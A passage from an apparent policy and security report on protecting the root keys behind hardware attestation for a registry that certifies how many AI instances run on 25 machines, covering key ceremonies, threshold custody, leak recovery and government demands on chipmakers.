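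ICANN moved the ceremony to El Segundo and had four representatives send in their deposit-box keys, with staff acting as their surrogates, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) includes the broadcast from 23 April, when the few staff present signed keys for three calendar quarters instead of one.

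IANA had changed its policy about two weeks earlier to allow the extra signatures. It held those for later quarters and released them to Verisign on roughly the normal schedule, as ICANN's *SKR 2020-Q4 Has been Transmitted to Verisign* (2020) records. The extra signatures gave everyone time, but for that ceremony ICANN's staff had the device, the boxes and the keys to the boxes. The only remaining outside controls were the representatives' consent and the public broadcast. ICANN's rules still let its management approve departures from the normal controls in a disaster if it documents them.

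Custodians with true key shares could have signed from home over the internet. This would have been a considerable advantage, but each would have had to protect their own computer.

Signing ahead worked because Verisign could decide months in advance which keys it would use. It would work badly for a trusted-version list. If Intel's custodians signed lists for the next three quarters, the later ones would be wrong as soon as somebody found a new firmware flaw.

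#### Replacing the key in October 2026

A root key also has to be replaceable, and replacing one can take a long time even when nothing is wrong, as the DNS shows. The servers that look up names for users are called resolvers, and every resolver that checks signatures has a copy of the public root key. If ICANN starts signing with a new key that a resolver doesn't recognise, the resolver's users lose access to websites and email.

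ICANN first changed the key on 11 October 2018, a year late, because measurements suggested that some resolvers were not ready. It then planned to change the key every three years, but the pandemic upset this plan (Wessels and Arends, 2026, *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*). ICANN generated a replacement in 2023 but abandoned it because the manufacturer of the devices protecting it was ending support for them. ICANN then bought devices from another manufacturer and generated the present key on 26 April 2024.

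The new public key appeared in the root zone on 11 January 2025, signed with the old key. Many resolvers are set up to trust a new key after seeing it there for 30 days, and the share that recognised this one rose sharply in February. After about 500 days, more than 95% of the resolvers that report which keys they trust recognised the new key. About 3.5% of these resolvers still listed the 2010 key, which ICANN had revoked in 2019.

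The new key took over on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) reports that ICANN announced four days later that the change had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no large failures in the first days. One administrator reported that mail servers running an older version of Ubuntu could no longer look up signed domains, and that email was piling up. The owner of an ASUS router reported that its firmware had only the old key.

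The replacement took place 21 months after the new key was published, and it went well. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* schedules the old key's revocation for 11 January 2027 and its removal for 22 March. ICANN plans to generate an ECDSA key in 2027 and retire the present RSA key in 2029.

Replacing the root key would be harder for Intel. Its verifiers don't appear to have a common way to receive a new root automatically, and nobody publishes figures on how many have adopted one. A group of custodians that took over Intel's root would do well to set up a way to distribute new roots and report their adoption before it needed to replace the key.

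### Giving independent bodies true shares

Suppose Intel shared control of its root key with a university, an auditing firm, a cloud company and a public agency, and any three of the five could sign. Intel could no longer certify a fake chip alone, but any three of the others could certify one without Intel, and they know much less than Intel about which chips are real.

A safer rule would require Intel's own signature and a second one that three of the four outsiders make together. Intel and three outsiders would then have to collude to sign anything fraudulent. However, verifiers would have to check two signatures instead of one, and Intel alone, or any two of the outsiders, could stop all signing.

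The outsiders would also have to share control of the intermediate keys, which Intel uses constantly to certify chips. Richardson describes the usual compromise, in which the root key is kept offline but the key below it can sign at any time, because staff who have to wait days for a signature may work around the controls. Four ceremonies a year are enough for the DNS, but to certify chips, the custodians' computers would have to sign automatically under fixed rules. For example, the computers could refuse to certify a second key for the same chip and firmware version.

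The company Phala, which develops the open-source dstack system for running programs in protected virtual machines, has proposed a different use of threshold custody. In its design, independent nodes jointly hold the root secret of a new key service. The nodes check a machine's ordinary attestation report, such as one from Intel's DCAP, and give the program its keys if the report passes. Phala claims that an attacker would typically have to control two-thirds of the nodes (six of nine, for example), and that the service would keep working if a third of them (three of nine) failed.

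People already use dstack, but Phala presents the threshold version as a proposal and reports no deployment of it. The design would let a program move to another machine and keep its keys, and if researchers broke one line of processors, the nodes could exclude the whole line. But the nodes would still rely on Intel's report to decide whether an Intel machine is genuine, and anyone who forged that report convincingly would get the keys. Phala therefore goes too far in claiming that the design removes dependence on particular chipmakers.

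### Making witnesses sign too

The chipmaker can also keep its key while outsiders confirm that they have seen what it signs. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2016) proposed this in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*. Their system, CoSi, works as follows:

1. An authority sends a statement to a large group of witnesses, who pass it along a branching tree so that the authority doesn't have to contact each one.
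2. Each witness records the statement and makes whatever checks it can.
3. The witnesses' signatures travel back up the tree and combine into one short signature, with a note of who was absent.
4. Anyone who receives the statement accepts it only if enough witnesses have signed.

In tests of a prototype, more than 8,000 witnesses cosigned a statement in under two seconds.

The witnesses make the statement hard to keep secret, but they do not promise that it is true. Somebody who steals the authority's key therefore cannot use it on one victim without showing the result to everyone else. Certificate Transparency has a similar aim, but a browser accepts a log's promise to publish a certificate later. With CoSi, the witnesses have seen the statement before anyone accepts it, and the recipient can check this offline.

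Witness signatures would suit trusted-version lists very well. If verifiers required signatures from seven of ten known witnesses, Intel could not quietly give one data centre a lenient list. For chip certificates, the witnesses could check for duplicate keys, but like the monitors of a public log, they couldn't tell whether an unfamiliar chip exists.

Witness cosigning would probably be easier to introduce than shared custody, because Intel wouldn't have to give up its keys or change its processors. But it protects only those who insist on the extra signatures.

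### What the factory would have to change

None of these arrangements helps if one company still knows every chip's secret, because anyone with Intel's copy can forge reports without involving the custodians or the witnesses. For custody to prevent such forgery, a registry would need chips that are made differently.

Richardson compares several ways to give a device its private key. The device can generate the key itself, the factory can generate it and write it in, or both can compute it from a shared secret seed. Intel's single-processor design resembles the shared-seed method. Richardson points out that a manufacturer can destroy the seed after issuing the certificate, but Intel still uses its copy after each security update.

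The registry would want the chip to generate its own secret and release only a public key. But a chip with a poor source of randomness can produce a key that others can guess, and researchers have broken keys in certified smart cards for this reason. The factory could mix in random numbers from outside custodians, but its equipment would handle those numbers before they reached the chip, so the chip's own source would still have to be good. Richardson adds that production managers dislike on-chip key generation because the assembly line may have to wait for a certificate.

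Security updates would need another solution. A permanent key could sit in a small circuit that ordinary firmware cannot read, and the circuit could sign the new chip key after each update. Intel would certify the permanent key once, at the factory, and would not need to keep a copy of any secret. A flaw in that circuit would be very serious, since no update could replace the key. Machines with several processors would have to register by sending Intel a public key instead of the encrypted platform keys they send now.

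The custodians would also need to know that each public key came from a chip. If they rely on a list from Intel, Intel can add a key held on an ordinary laptop, and all of them will sign it in good faith. They could install their own equipment at the factory's final test station to read the key from each processor and count the processors that pass. Even then, they would have to trust that the design contains no hidden way to extract the secret. An inspector could investigate this only by studying the plans and taking apart a sample of finished chips.

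Processors already in use would keep the secrets that Intel put in their fuses, so the owner of the 25 machines would have to replace those processors before the registry could rely on the new arrangement.

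## Estimating the risk of failure and planning the recovery

Shared custody can fail because a thief gathers enough shares to sign a false certificate, or because the honest custodians can't gather enough to sign a genuine one. A higher threshold makes forgery harder, but it also makes it more likely that nobody can sign. NIST describes threshold cryptography as typically involving a trade-off between security properties such as secrecy and availability.

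### Choosing the threshold

Suppose each custodian has a 2% chance each year of falling to a thief or a corrupt insider, independently of the others. If one custodian holds the whole key, the yearly risk of forgery is 2%. With three of five, at least three custodians have to fall, and the chance of that is

10(0.02)³(0.98)² + 5(0.02)⁴(0.98) + (0.02)⁵ ≈ 0.000078,

or about 0.008%. The 10 is the number of ways to pick three custodians from five, and the 5 is the number of ways to pick four. Splitting the key has made forgery more than 250 times less likely.

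Suppose also that each custodian is unavailable 5% of the time, through illness, travel or broken equipment. The group cannot sign if three or more are unavailable at once. The same formula with 0.05 in place of 0.02 and 0.95 in place of 0.98 gives about 0.12%, or ten hours a year. If all five have to sign, a single absence stops them, which happens about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵).

| Custodians needed | Chance of forgery in a year | Share of the time nobody can sign |
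|---|---|---|
| The only one | 2% | 5% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.38% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00008% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.0000003% | 23% |

The problem in the last row has happened to professional cryptographers. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports that the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to void its 2025 election. Three trustees each held part of the key needed to decrypt the result, the rules required all three parts, and one trustee lost his. According to NDTV, the association has since decided to require only two parts. Under the 5% assumption, that change would cut the time without a quorum from about 14% to 0.7%.

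Losing a share is also worse than a custodian's temporary absence, because the loss lasts until the share is replaced. If one of five custodians loses its share and nobody replaces it, three of the remaining four have to be present, and the time without a quorum rises from 0.12% to 1.4%.

Stolen shares can accumulate in the same way. The 0.008% risk applies only if a thief has to rob three custodians within one year. If nobody notices the thefts, the thief could take ten years. Each custodian would then have an 18% chance of having been robbed, and the chance that at least three had been would be about 4.6%. Custodians can prevent this accumulation by refreshing their shares every year, which leaves the key unchanged but means old shares can't be combined with new ones. That would cut the ten-year risk to about 0.08%. With a root certificate that lasts until 2049, yearly refreshing matters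 more than the choice between three and four signers.

How much a delay matters depends on what the key does. Intel rarely uses its root key to certify a new intermediate authority, but it also uses the key to sign the revocation list for those authorities. Each list includes a date for the next update, so the custodians have to meet periodically even when nothing is wrong. If they start a few weeks before that date, a ten-hour delay does no harm.

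### When one cause takes all five

The calculation so far treats the custodians as independent. In practice they may all use the same signing device, or run the same software. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a flaw in something they share exposes all five shares. The risk of forgery becomes

0.01 + (0.99 × 0.000078) ≈ 0.0101,

or about 1%. That is half the risk of a single holder, instead of less than a two-hundredth of it. Requiring four or five signatures makes almost no difference, because the thief has all five shares anyway.

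The custodians would be safer using different equipment from one another. If only two of them use the flawed product, the thief still has to compromise one of the other three, and the total risk falls to about 0.07%. A sensible rule is that no single product, supplier or administrator should have access to enough shares to meet the threshold.

Nobody has the records to say whether 1% is right, but common causes do occur. eMudhra's eight weak keys all came from one script, and the pandemic kept most of the DNS root key's outside representatives at home at the same time. ICANN's estimate for the DNS root covers only dishonest individuals, so a flaw in the signing device would add to the risk.

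### Chip keys leak however well the root is kept

In a 2025 physical attack, researchers extracted genuine signing keys from up-to-date servers using equipment that cost under $1,000 (SecurityWeek, *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*). Intel (*TEE.fail*, 2025) and AMD (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025) both called the attack out of scope, and AMD plans no mitigations.

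A year later, SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* described newer research in which equipment costing under $200 was enough to forge attestation on Intel TDX. Both companies again replied that their products do not defend against physical access. However, AMD has sometimes fixed attacks outside its stated scope. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware fixes from December 2025 for a different physical attack.

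For the registry, a leaked chip key can undo all the work of protecting the root. Suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody has taken the key of any given machine. The chance that at least one of the 25 keys has leaked is then

1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 22%.

If a single holder keeps the root key, with a 2% risk of compromise, the total risk of forgery is about 24%. Splitting the key among five custodians, three of whom must cooperate to use it, lowers the total to about 22%. This calculation treats the 25 machines as independent, although one owner has physical access to all of them and could extract every key. Spending money on inspections and sealed cases would probably reduce the registry's risk more than spending it on additional custodians.

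The root key still deserves strong protection because a thief who stole it could create valid credentials for any number of fake machines, whereas a chip key authenticates only one.

### What recovery involves

| Failure | Who can act first | How long recovery takes | Machines lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked chip key | The registry, then the chipmaker | Hours to reject the machine, days or longer to restore it | That machine, permanently if its built-in secret leaked |
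| Outdated trusted-version list | The verifier | A day to get a new list, then days or weeks to update machines | Only those too old to receive updates |
| Leaked intermediate key | Whoever controls the root key | Days to revoke it, probably weeks to reissue certificates | None permanently, but a whole class stops passing |
| Leaked root key | Every verifier separately | Days for the most attentive, possibly years for the rest | None permanently, but all stop passing for a time |

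These times are rough estimates. No chipmaker appears to have published an account of recovering from a leaked intermediate or root key.

### A leaked chip key

The registry can protect itself immediately by removing the machine's identifier from its list of 25. Other relying parties have to wait until the chipmaker revokes the certificate and their own verifiers download the new revocation list.

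Whether the machine can be trusted again depends on what leaked. Asad and colleagues explain that a thief with an AMD chip key for one firmware version can't work out the key for another. So the owner can install newer firmware, AMD can certify the new key, and the registry can reject reports from the old version.

An update does not help if the chip's underlying secret has leaked. Asad and colleagues describe how researchers extracted it from AMD's Milan server processors through a chain of firmware flaws, without physical access. With that secret, they could forge reports for any firmware version, including future ones. AMD patched the flaw that began the attack, but the registry would have to permanently reject any processor whose secret had already leaked.

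Intel's multi-processor machines can also recover through a factory reset, which replaces the platform keys with new random ones. An inspector could watch the reset and re-registration, record the machine's new identifier and seal the case. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a post on Intel's customer forum, Elod asked which recovery methods Intel supports, how long they take, and whether a physical audit and a locked case would make the result trustworthy. Elod pointed out that a thief could take a key months or years before a company installs the processor, especially if the chip is second-hand. The post had no reply in late November 2025, so the registry should get Intel's confirmation before relying on this procedure.

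A leaked chip key is the hardest of these failures to notice, because a careful forger's report looks genuine. The registry could look for:

- two different reports that carry the same chip identifier at the same moment
- a firmware version that the owner never installed
- a measurement that matches no known program
- a broken seal
- reports that keep arriving after an inspector, on an unannounced visit, has switched the machine off.

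The last test would catch a forger who sends the false reports automatically from another computer, but not an owner who stops them as soon as the inspector walks in.

### An outdated trusted-version list

A verifier may unknowingly check machines against old rules even if nobody has stolen anything, because Intel signs a new list for each round of security updates but the older list stays valid for a time. Beekman (2025) writes in *Act now* that valid lists used to be at most six weeks apart. Intel extended this to six months for its March 2024 update and to twelve months for its November 2024 update. Beekman works for Fortanix, which sells attestation services, but Intel's own dates confirm the twelve months.

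Intel published list 21, which covers flaws in TDX, on 10 February 2026, according to its *Platform Security Guidance*. A verifier that makes an ordinary request does not receive it until 10 February 2027. In March 2026 such a verifier would still have received list 18, although Intel had already published three newer lists. The owner of the 25 machines could therefore have left known flaws unrepaired and still passed every check.

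In *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, Scott_R_Intel presents the delay as part of giving customers more choice. The verifier can ask for the newest list by adding "early" to its request, or ask for a particular list by number. Since April 2025, Intel has also published a signed record of recent list numbers. Before that, Beekman explains, a verifier that relied only on Intel's signatures could not tell which of two valid lists was newer.

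The warning sign is therefore a number on the verifier's list that is lower than the newest number Intel has published. The registry should compare the two every day. It should not rely on the security advisories reported by Intel's checking library. Intel found that the library could omit advisories about TDX and fixed the fault only in late 2025, although the library still correctly reported whether a machine was up to date.

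Once the registry has the new list, out-of-date machines fail attestation until their owners repair them. For list 21, the owner can update TDX without restarting the machine if its virtualisation software supports this. List 20 required new startup firmware from the machine's manufacturer, which can take longer to arrive. A restart would also stop every instance on the machine, so the registry needs to announce in advance how many days owners will have to make repairs.

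AMD's reports include the firmware version behind the signing key, and each verifier sets its own minimum. Asad and colleagues note that AMD takes some time to supply new certificates after an update, and that machines can keep signing with the old key in the meantime. A registry that raised its minimum on the day of release would reject some owners who had updated promptly.

Once a processor reaches the end of its servicing life, Intel stops updating it and gives it no positive result on the next new list. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s, so a registry that chose SGX would need to move to TDX by then.

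### A leaked intermediate key

A thief with one of Intel's intermediate keys can certify false chips but cannot create further certificate authorities, because Intel's certificates limit the length of the chain. To stop the thief, whoever controls the root key has to sign a new revocation list that includes the stolen key's certificate. A high signing threshold could delay this step. If all five custodians have to sign and one is unreachable, the forgeries continue until that custodian returns.

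Verifiers then have to fetch the new list. A verifier that relies on a stored copy may accept false chips until the copy expires, so the registry should download the root's revocation list directly and often.

Revoking an intermediate key also cuts off the uncompromised machines that depend on it. Intel has only two intermediate authorities for chips, so revoking one would make roughly half of the hierarchy fail attestation. AMD has a separate intermediate key for each processor family, so revoking one would affect only that family.

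The chips are still sound. Intel can create a new intermediate key and use it to sign the chips' existing public keys again, provided its records, unlike DigiNotar's, reliably show which keys it certified before the theft. If Intel had lost those records, owners who registered their machines indirectly would have to resubmit their manifests, because Intel does not keep those machines' platform keys.

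Intel would be most likely to notice the theft, by finding a chip certificate that is not in its records. The registry might notice a second certificate, with a different key, for a machine that was already declared. Both can check only the certificates that somebody shows them, so a thief who used one false chip against one careless verifier could go unnoticed for a long time.

### A leaked or lost root key

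If the root key is stolen, no higher key can revoke it. A revocation list signed with the root key would prove little, because the thief can sign lists too. Asad and colleagues advise verifiers to keep their own fixed copy of AMD's root certificate, so that an attacker can't substitute a false one. After a theft, each verifier has to replace its own copy.

Browser makers dropped the certificate authority DigiNotar within days, but replacing the DNS root key took 21 months. Replacing an attestation root key could take closer to 21 months, because not all verifiers update themselves as browsers do. In an emergency, verifiers also could not trust an announcement signed with the old key.

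The chipmaker can shorten the recovery by generating a spare root key in advance and getting verifiers to store its public half. After a theft, the verifiers would only have to switch to the spare. The spare needs different custodians and equipment, since a flaw that exposed the first key might otherwise expose both. All machines would need certificates under the new root, but none would need new hardware unless the thief had also taken the chips' own secrets.

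The clearest sign of a stolen root key would be an intermediate certificate that no custodian remembers approving. To detect one, the custodians should keep separate records of everything they sign and compare them with the certificates in circulation.

Custodians could also lose the root key, if too many of them lost their shares. Everyone would notice at the next attempt to sign. The intermediate keys would still certify chips, so there would be no immediate emergency, but nobody could revoke a stolen intermediate key. Checks would also begin to fail once the root's last revocation list expired, so the custodians would have until then to bring a new root into use.

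### Certificates issued before anyone noticed

Count certificates that the registry issued while a thief had a chip key remain unreliable after the key is replaced. Suppose the registry discovers in December that a machine's key leaked at an unknown time, and an inspector last checked the machine in March. The registry then has no sound evidence about that machine since March. It should withdraw the certificates for that period or reissue them with a limit of at most 96 instances on the other 24 machines and an unknown number on this one.

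## Preparing for court orders and secret government demands

A government can order a key holder to hand over its root key and forbid it to tell anyone. The risk to the registry is greatest when the government itself wants to hide extra instances. Suppose the 25 machines belong to a national laboratory, and other countries rely on the registry's certificate that at most 100 instances run there. The laboratory's government could order a chipmaker under its jurisdiction to help forge the attestation reports.

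### Four demands and the traces they leave

| Demand | What the government gains | Public trace |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over a signing key | It can certify any number of fake machines | None from the handover; each false certificate, if verifiers require public logging |
| Sign something false | One false certificate or list | The signed statement, if it has to pass through logs or witnesses |
| Disclose chip secrets | It can forge reports for those chips | Usually none |
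| Stop signing, or revoke | Sound machines fail their checks | The failures, though perhaps not the order |

A key holder can make a demand to hand over the key harder to meet by keeping it in a device that never releases it. A government that seized the device would still need the credentials to activate it. But a court could order the holder to sign with the device, and this compelled signing would produce a certificate with a valid signature but false contents.

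Orders to hand over Intel's copies of chip secrets are the hardest to detect, because forgeries made with those secrets leave nothing for a log or a witness to record.

An order to revoke or to stop signing can't stay hidden for long, because secure machines start to fail their checks. An order not to revoke, or to keep listing a flawed firmware version as current, is harder to detect. Verifiers that make an ordinary request already wait up to a year for some of Intel's lists, so outsiders could hardly tell an ordered delay from a normal one.

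### Soghoian and Stamm on compelled certificates

Soghoian and Stamm, in *Certified Lies*, worked out this danger for web certificates in 2010. Their argument has five premises:

1. Browsers trust all their root certificate authorities equally. Microsoft accepted 264 at the time, and any of them could certify any website.
2. Governments routinely compel companies to help with surveillance. One secure email provider had to add a hidden back door that stole users' encryption keys, and an electronics company had to switch on the microphone in a suspect's car.
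3. A certificate authority will obey a lawful order.
4. Obeying is easy, because the authority only has to skip its identity check. It could also issue an intermediate certificate, which the government could reuse indefinitely without the authority's knowledge.
5. The victim's browser shows the usual lock icon, so the victim notices nothing.

They conclude that any government with a trusted certificate authority in its territory can impersonate any website.

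Soghoian and Stamm's technical premises were sound in 2010, but their legal premises are weaker, because a power to demand help with surveillance may not include a power to demand a lie. They concede this in a footnote. US wiretap law calls for help that interferes as little as possible with a company's service, and a false certificate would undermine the service that a certificate authority sells. They add that an order to lie would raise serious free-speech problems under the First Amendment.

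They also admit they had no direct evidence of anyone using the attack. Their best indirect evidence was a brochure from Packet Forensics, an Arizona company that sold a small device for intercepting encrypted connections. The brochure invited government customers to load the device with keys they had obtained, "potentially by court order". This suggests the company expected such customers, but it doesn't show that a certificate authority ever signed anything for them.

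Their analysis of when a government would use a false certificate is useful to the registry. American police who want records from an American bank can order the bank to supply them. A government has reason to use a false certificate when the company with the information is out of its reach, for example if Finland wanted to read an American visitor's Gmail over a hotel's network. Similarly, a government that wants to count the minds on its own territory can send inspectors. It needs a forged attestation report only to deceive somebody it can't command, such as a foreign registry.

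#### What public logging has changed

Chrome has required public logging of new web certificates since 2018. A government that compels a certificate authority to issue a false certificate now has to either let it appear in the public logs or also compel enough log operators to promise to record it and then leave it out.

Public logs reveal misuse only if someone checks them. In October 2023 the operators of jabber.ru, a Russian messaging service, found that an unknown party had been intercepting its traffic at two hosting companies in Germany for months. The interceptor had valid certificates from Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority. It had apparently obtained them without any help from Let's Encrypt, by controlling the servers' network connection and so passing the automatic identity check. The operators suspected a lawful wiretap, but nobody has confirmed this. The certificates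 had been in the public logs all along, but the operators discovered the interception only when one of them expired.

Kazakhstan had no trusted certificate authority it could use in this way. In 2019 it told its citizens to install a government root certificate on their devices, and Google, Mozilla and Apple blocked it within weeks. Governments evidently want to intercept encrypted traffic, but there seems to be no confirmed case of a court ordering a certificate authority to issue a false certificate.

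### Lavabit, 2013 to 2014

The best-known order to hand over a key concerned Lavabit, an encrypted email service in Texas with about 400,000 customers. In June 2013 the FBI obtained an order for data about one customer, later identified in a badly redacted court file as Edward Snowden. In July it obtained a warrant for the private keys that protected every customer's connection. Ladar Levison, the owner, offered to extract that customer's data himself, but prosecutors rejected his terms.

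On 2 August Levison handed over the keys as eleven pages of tiny print. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied a usable copy, which he did two days after the ruling. He closed the service on 8 August, and a court order forbade him to explain why.

In April 2014 a federal appeals court upheld the penalty. It found that Lavabit had not raised its main arguments in the lower court, so the appeals court never decided whether the government could demand such a key. GoDaddy had already revoked the certificate it had issued for the key, because the unsealed court files showed that somebody other than Lavabit had a copy of the key.

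The FBI wanted one Lavabit customer's data and got a key that could be used to read every customer's, because Lavabit used the same key for all of them. A root key carries the same danger on a larger scale. A chipmaker that hands over even an intermediate key to satisfy an order about one machine lets the recipient imitate a whole class of processors.

### Apple and the FBI, 2016

In February 2016 a federal magistrate in California ordered Apple to write software that would remove the passcode protections from a dead gunman's iPhone. iPhones run only system software that Apple has signed, so Apple would also have had to sign the new software. This is the closest any public American case has come to forcing a company to sign software.

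Apple argued that the All Writs Act of 1789, the law behind the order, didn't give courts the power to issue it, and that the government can't force a company to write and sign code any more than it can force a person to speak. Prosecutors replied that they were asking for help with a single phone. In a footnote, they suggested that Apple might prefer to hand over its source code and signing key, and cited the Lavabit case.

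A judge in New York refused a similar request on 29 February. On 28 March the government dropped the California case because another party had unlocked the phone. Neither dispute reached an appeals court, so a custodian in the United States has to plan without knowing whether a court can make it sign.

### The British notices to Apple, 2025 and after

Under section 253 of Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the government can give a company a technical capability notice, which may require it to change its service so that the authorities can access data. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* explains that the government doesn't publish these notices and that gagging orders bar recipients from discussing them.

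Computer Weekly reports that Apple received such a notice in January 2025. In February Apple withdrew its strongest encryption option from Britain, and in March it challenged the notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance. The tribunal agreed to assume that the notice covered everything users store on iCloud.

The three judges in the case, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), describe what followed. The Home Office, the ministry responsible, wanted to keep even the existence of Apple's claim secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The *Financial Times* then reported a new order, issued in September, which according to Singh's *Apple vs UK Government* applied only to users in Britain. The tribunal dismissed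 Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought another in July 2026.

On 19 November 2026 the tribunal ruled that the government could no longer keep the notice's existence secret. According to Stanciuc (2026), *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*, the judges found that ministers, senior officials or advisers had authorised briefings to newspapers while the Home Office was refusing to confirm anything. The notice's contents remain secret for now, and the tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

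The public therefore learned about the notices mainly from leaks and from Apple's withdrawal of a product. In February 2026, the UK's information regulator decided that the Home Office could refuse to say whether it held any information about the notice (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). Two members of the US Congress wrote to the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the Attorney General and the Vice President but had forbidden it to give Congress further details. A chipmaker under a similar notice presumably could not warn a registry.

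One question for the 2027 hearing is whether the government can use a notice to regulate the security a company offers its customers. If it can, a notice might stop a chipmaker from deleting its copies of chip secrets, though it is unclear whether the Act covers chipmakers.

### What a national security letter can demand

A national security letter is a demand that the FBI can issue without a judge's approval, usually barring the recipient from disclosing it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the US government issued more than 11,000 in 2023. The paper, written by a Ritual employee, suggests that such a letter could make Intel or AMD disclose the signing keys of individual processors, but calls the idea speculative.

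The theory that a national security letter could compel a company to hand over signing keys has little legal support. The main statute covers communications companies and lets the FBI ask for a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records. In 2008 the Justice Department's own lawyers concluded that this list is complete. Other statutes cover financial and credit records. None of them mentions signing keys, and a company that sells processors may not count as a communications company. Recipients can challenge the demand and the gag in court. Nobody appears to have tested the theory, so the registry should focus more on preparing for warrants and court orders, which were used to obtain the key in the Lavabit case.

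The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works in secret, has broader powers. The statute that Soghoian and Stamm quote lets it demand technical help from a landlord, custodian or other specified person, but only for electronic surveillance. An order to deceive a foreign registry about the number of minds in a laboratory would need some other legal basis.

### Powers in China and Australia

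China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work and to keep what they learn of it secret. The law also requires intelligence agencies to respect people's rights, but it sets no clear limit on the kind of help required, and lawyers disagree about how far the duty to help extends. A registry that accepted processors from the Chinese chipmaker Hygon would be wise to assume that the Chinese government could obtain any secret Hygon keeps.

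Under Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018, a technical assistance notice requires a company to give help that it can already give, and a technical capability notice requires it to build something new. The Act covers makers of components for communications equipment, so it might apply to a chipmaker. People who reveal a notice without permission face up to five years in prison.

The Act also forbids any notice that would make a company introduce a "systemic weakness". An order to hand over a root key would surely create one, because every machine's attestation depends on that key, but an order to sign one false certificate or disclose one processor's secret might not. Ministers have said that the Act lets them pursue particular targets without weakening security for everyone else, and a false certificate for one machine could fit that description.

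### Pressure without an order

A government may not need legal power to compel a company that wants to please it. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion, money it had already awarded the company in grants. Two weeks earlier President Trump had called for Intel's chief executive to resign. The government took no seat on the board and promised to vote with the board on most matters, so the shares give it little say over what Intel signs. Its influence comes more from grants, military contracts and export licences. If a company secretly helps the government by choice, there is no order for a court to review.

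China has its own leverage as a buyer. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or kill switches.

The episode supports the argument that chipmakers can be trusted because a company caught helping one government could lose its customers everywhere else. The Ritual employee quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer, as saying much the same about cloud companies, where one whistleblower could destroy a business worth billions. But a secret known to two or three people may never reach a whistleblower, and the Ritual employee doubts that the argument holds for machines under a different legal system.

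### American bills on chip security

Congress is close to requiring some security features by law. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require that exported AI chips have a way to show whether someone has diverted them to a country such as China. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version a House committee approved in March 2026, which gives the department up to a year and lets it choose among methods such as inspections and location checks over a network.

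In a location check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip is at most about 300 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. This could help the registry, since an ordinary attestation report doesn't show where a machine is. But the reply has to carry the chip's signature, so anyone with a copy of the chip's secret could answer from a computer somewhere else.

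The bill was not yet law as of 4 December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two other measures on chip exports to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. Nvidia had just announced that it would require some cloud customers outside the United States to run its location-tracking software.

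The US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) doesn't appear to demand a remote kill switch. The draft states that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require one, although that wording would not forbid one. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, plans to go further next year with a bill requiring each advanced processor to verify a licence before going online.

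Under Foster's plan, whoever issued the licences could stop a machine from running, a power that no holder of an attestation root has today. When Intel revokes a chip, verifiers reject its reports, but the machine and any minds on it keep running. A registry meant to protect the minds as well as count them would want separate and stricter custody for the licensing key.

### Where to place the custodians

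Splitting a key protects it against a government only if the custodians are in the right places. Suppose there are *n* custodians, any *t* of them can sign, and one state can compel *k* of them. The state can't forge a signature if *k* is less than *t*. It can't block signing if the custodians beyond its reach can still form a quorum, which means *n* − *k* has to be at least *t*. To be safe from both,

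k ≤ t − 1 and k ≤ n − t.

With seven custodians, the limits are:

| Custodians needed to sign | Most that a state can reach without being able to forge | Most that it can reach without being able to block |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 of 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 of 7 | 5 | 1 |

A quorum of four tolerates the most compromised custodians, because a state that controls three can neither forge a signature nor block a legitimate one. Forgery is also hard to attempt in secret, since the state would have to ask a fourth custodian, who is free to refuse and tell the public.

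These limits work only if every other custodian is available. If a state orders three custodians to stop signing while a fourth is ill, the remaining three are too few to sign. To allow for one absence as well, the registry should ensure that no state can compel more than two of the seven.

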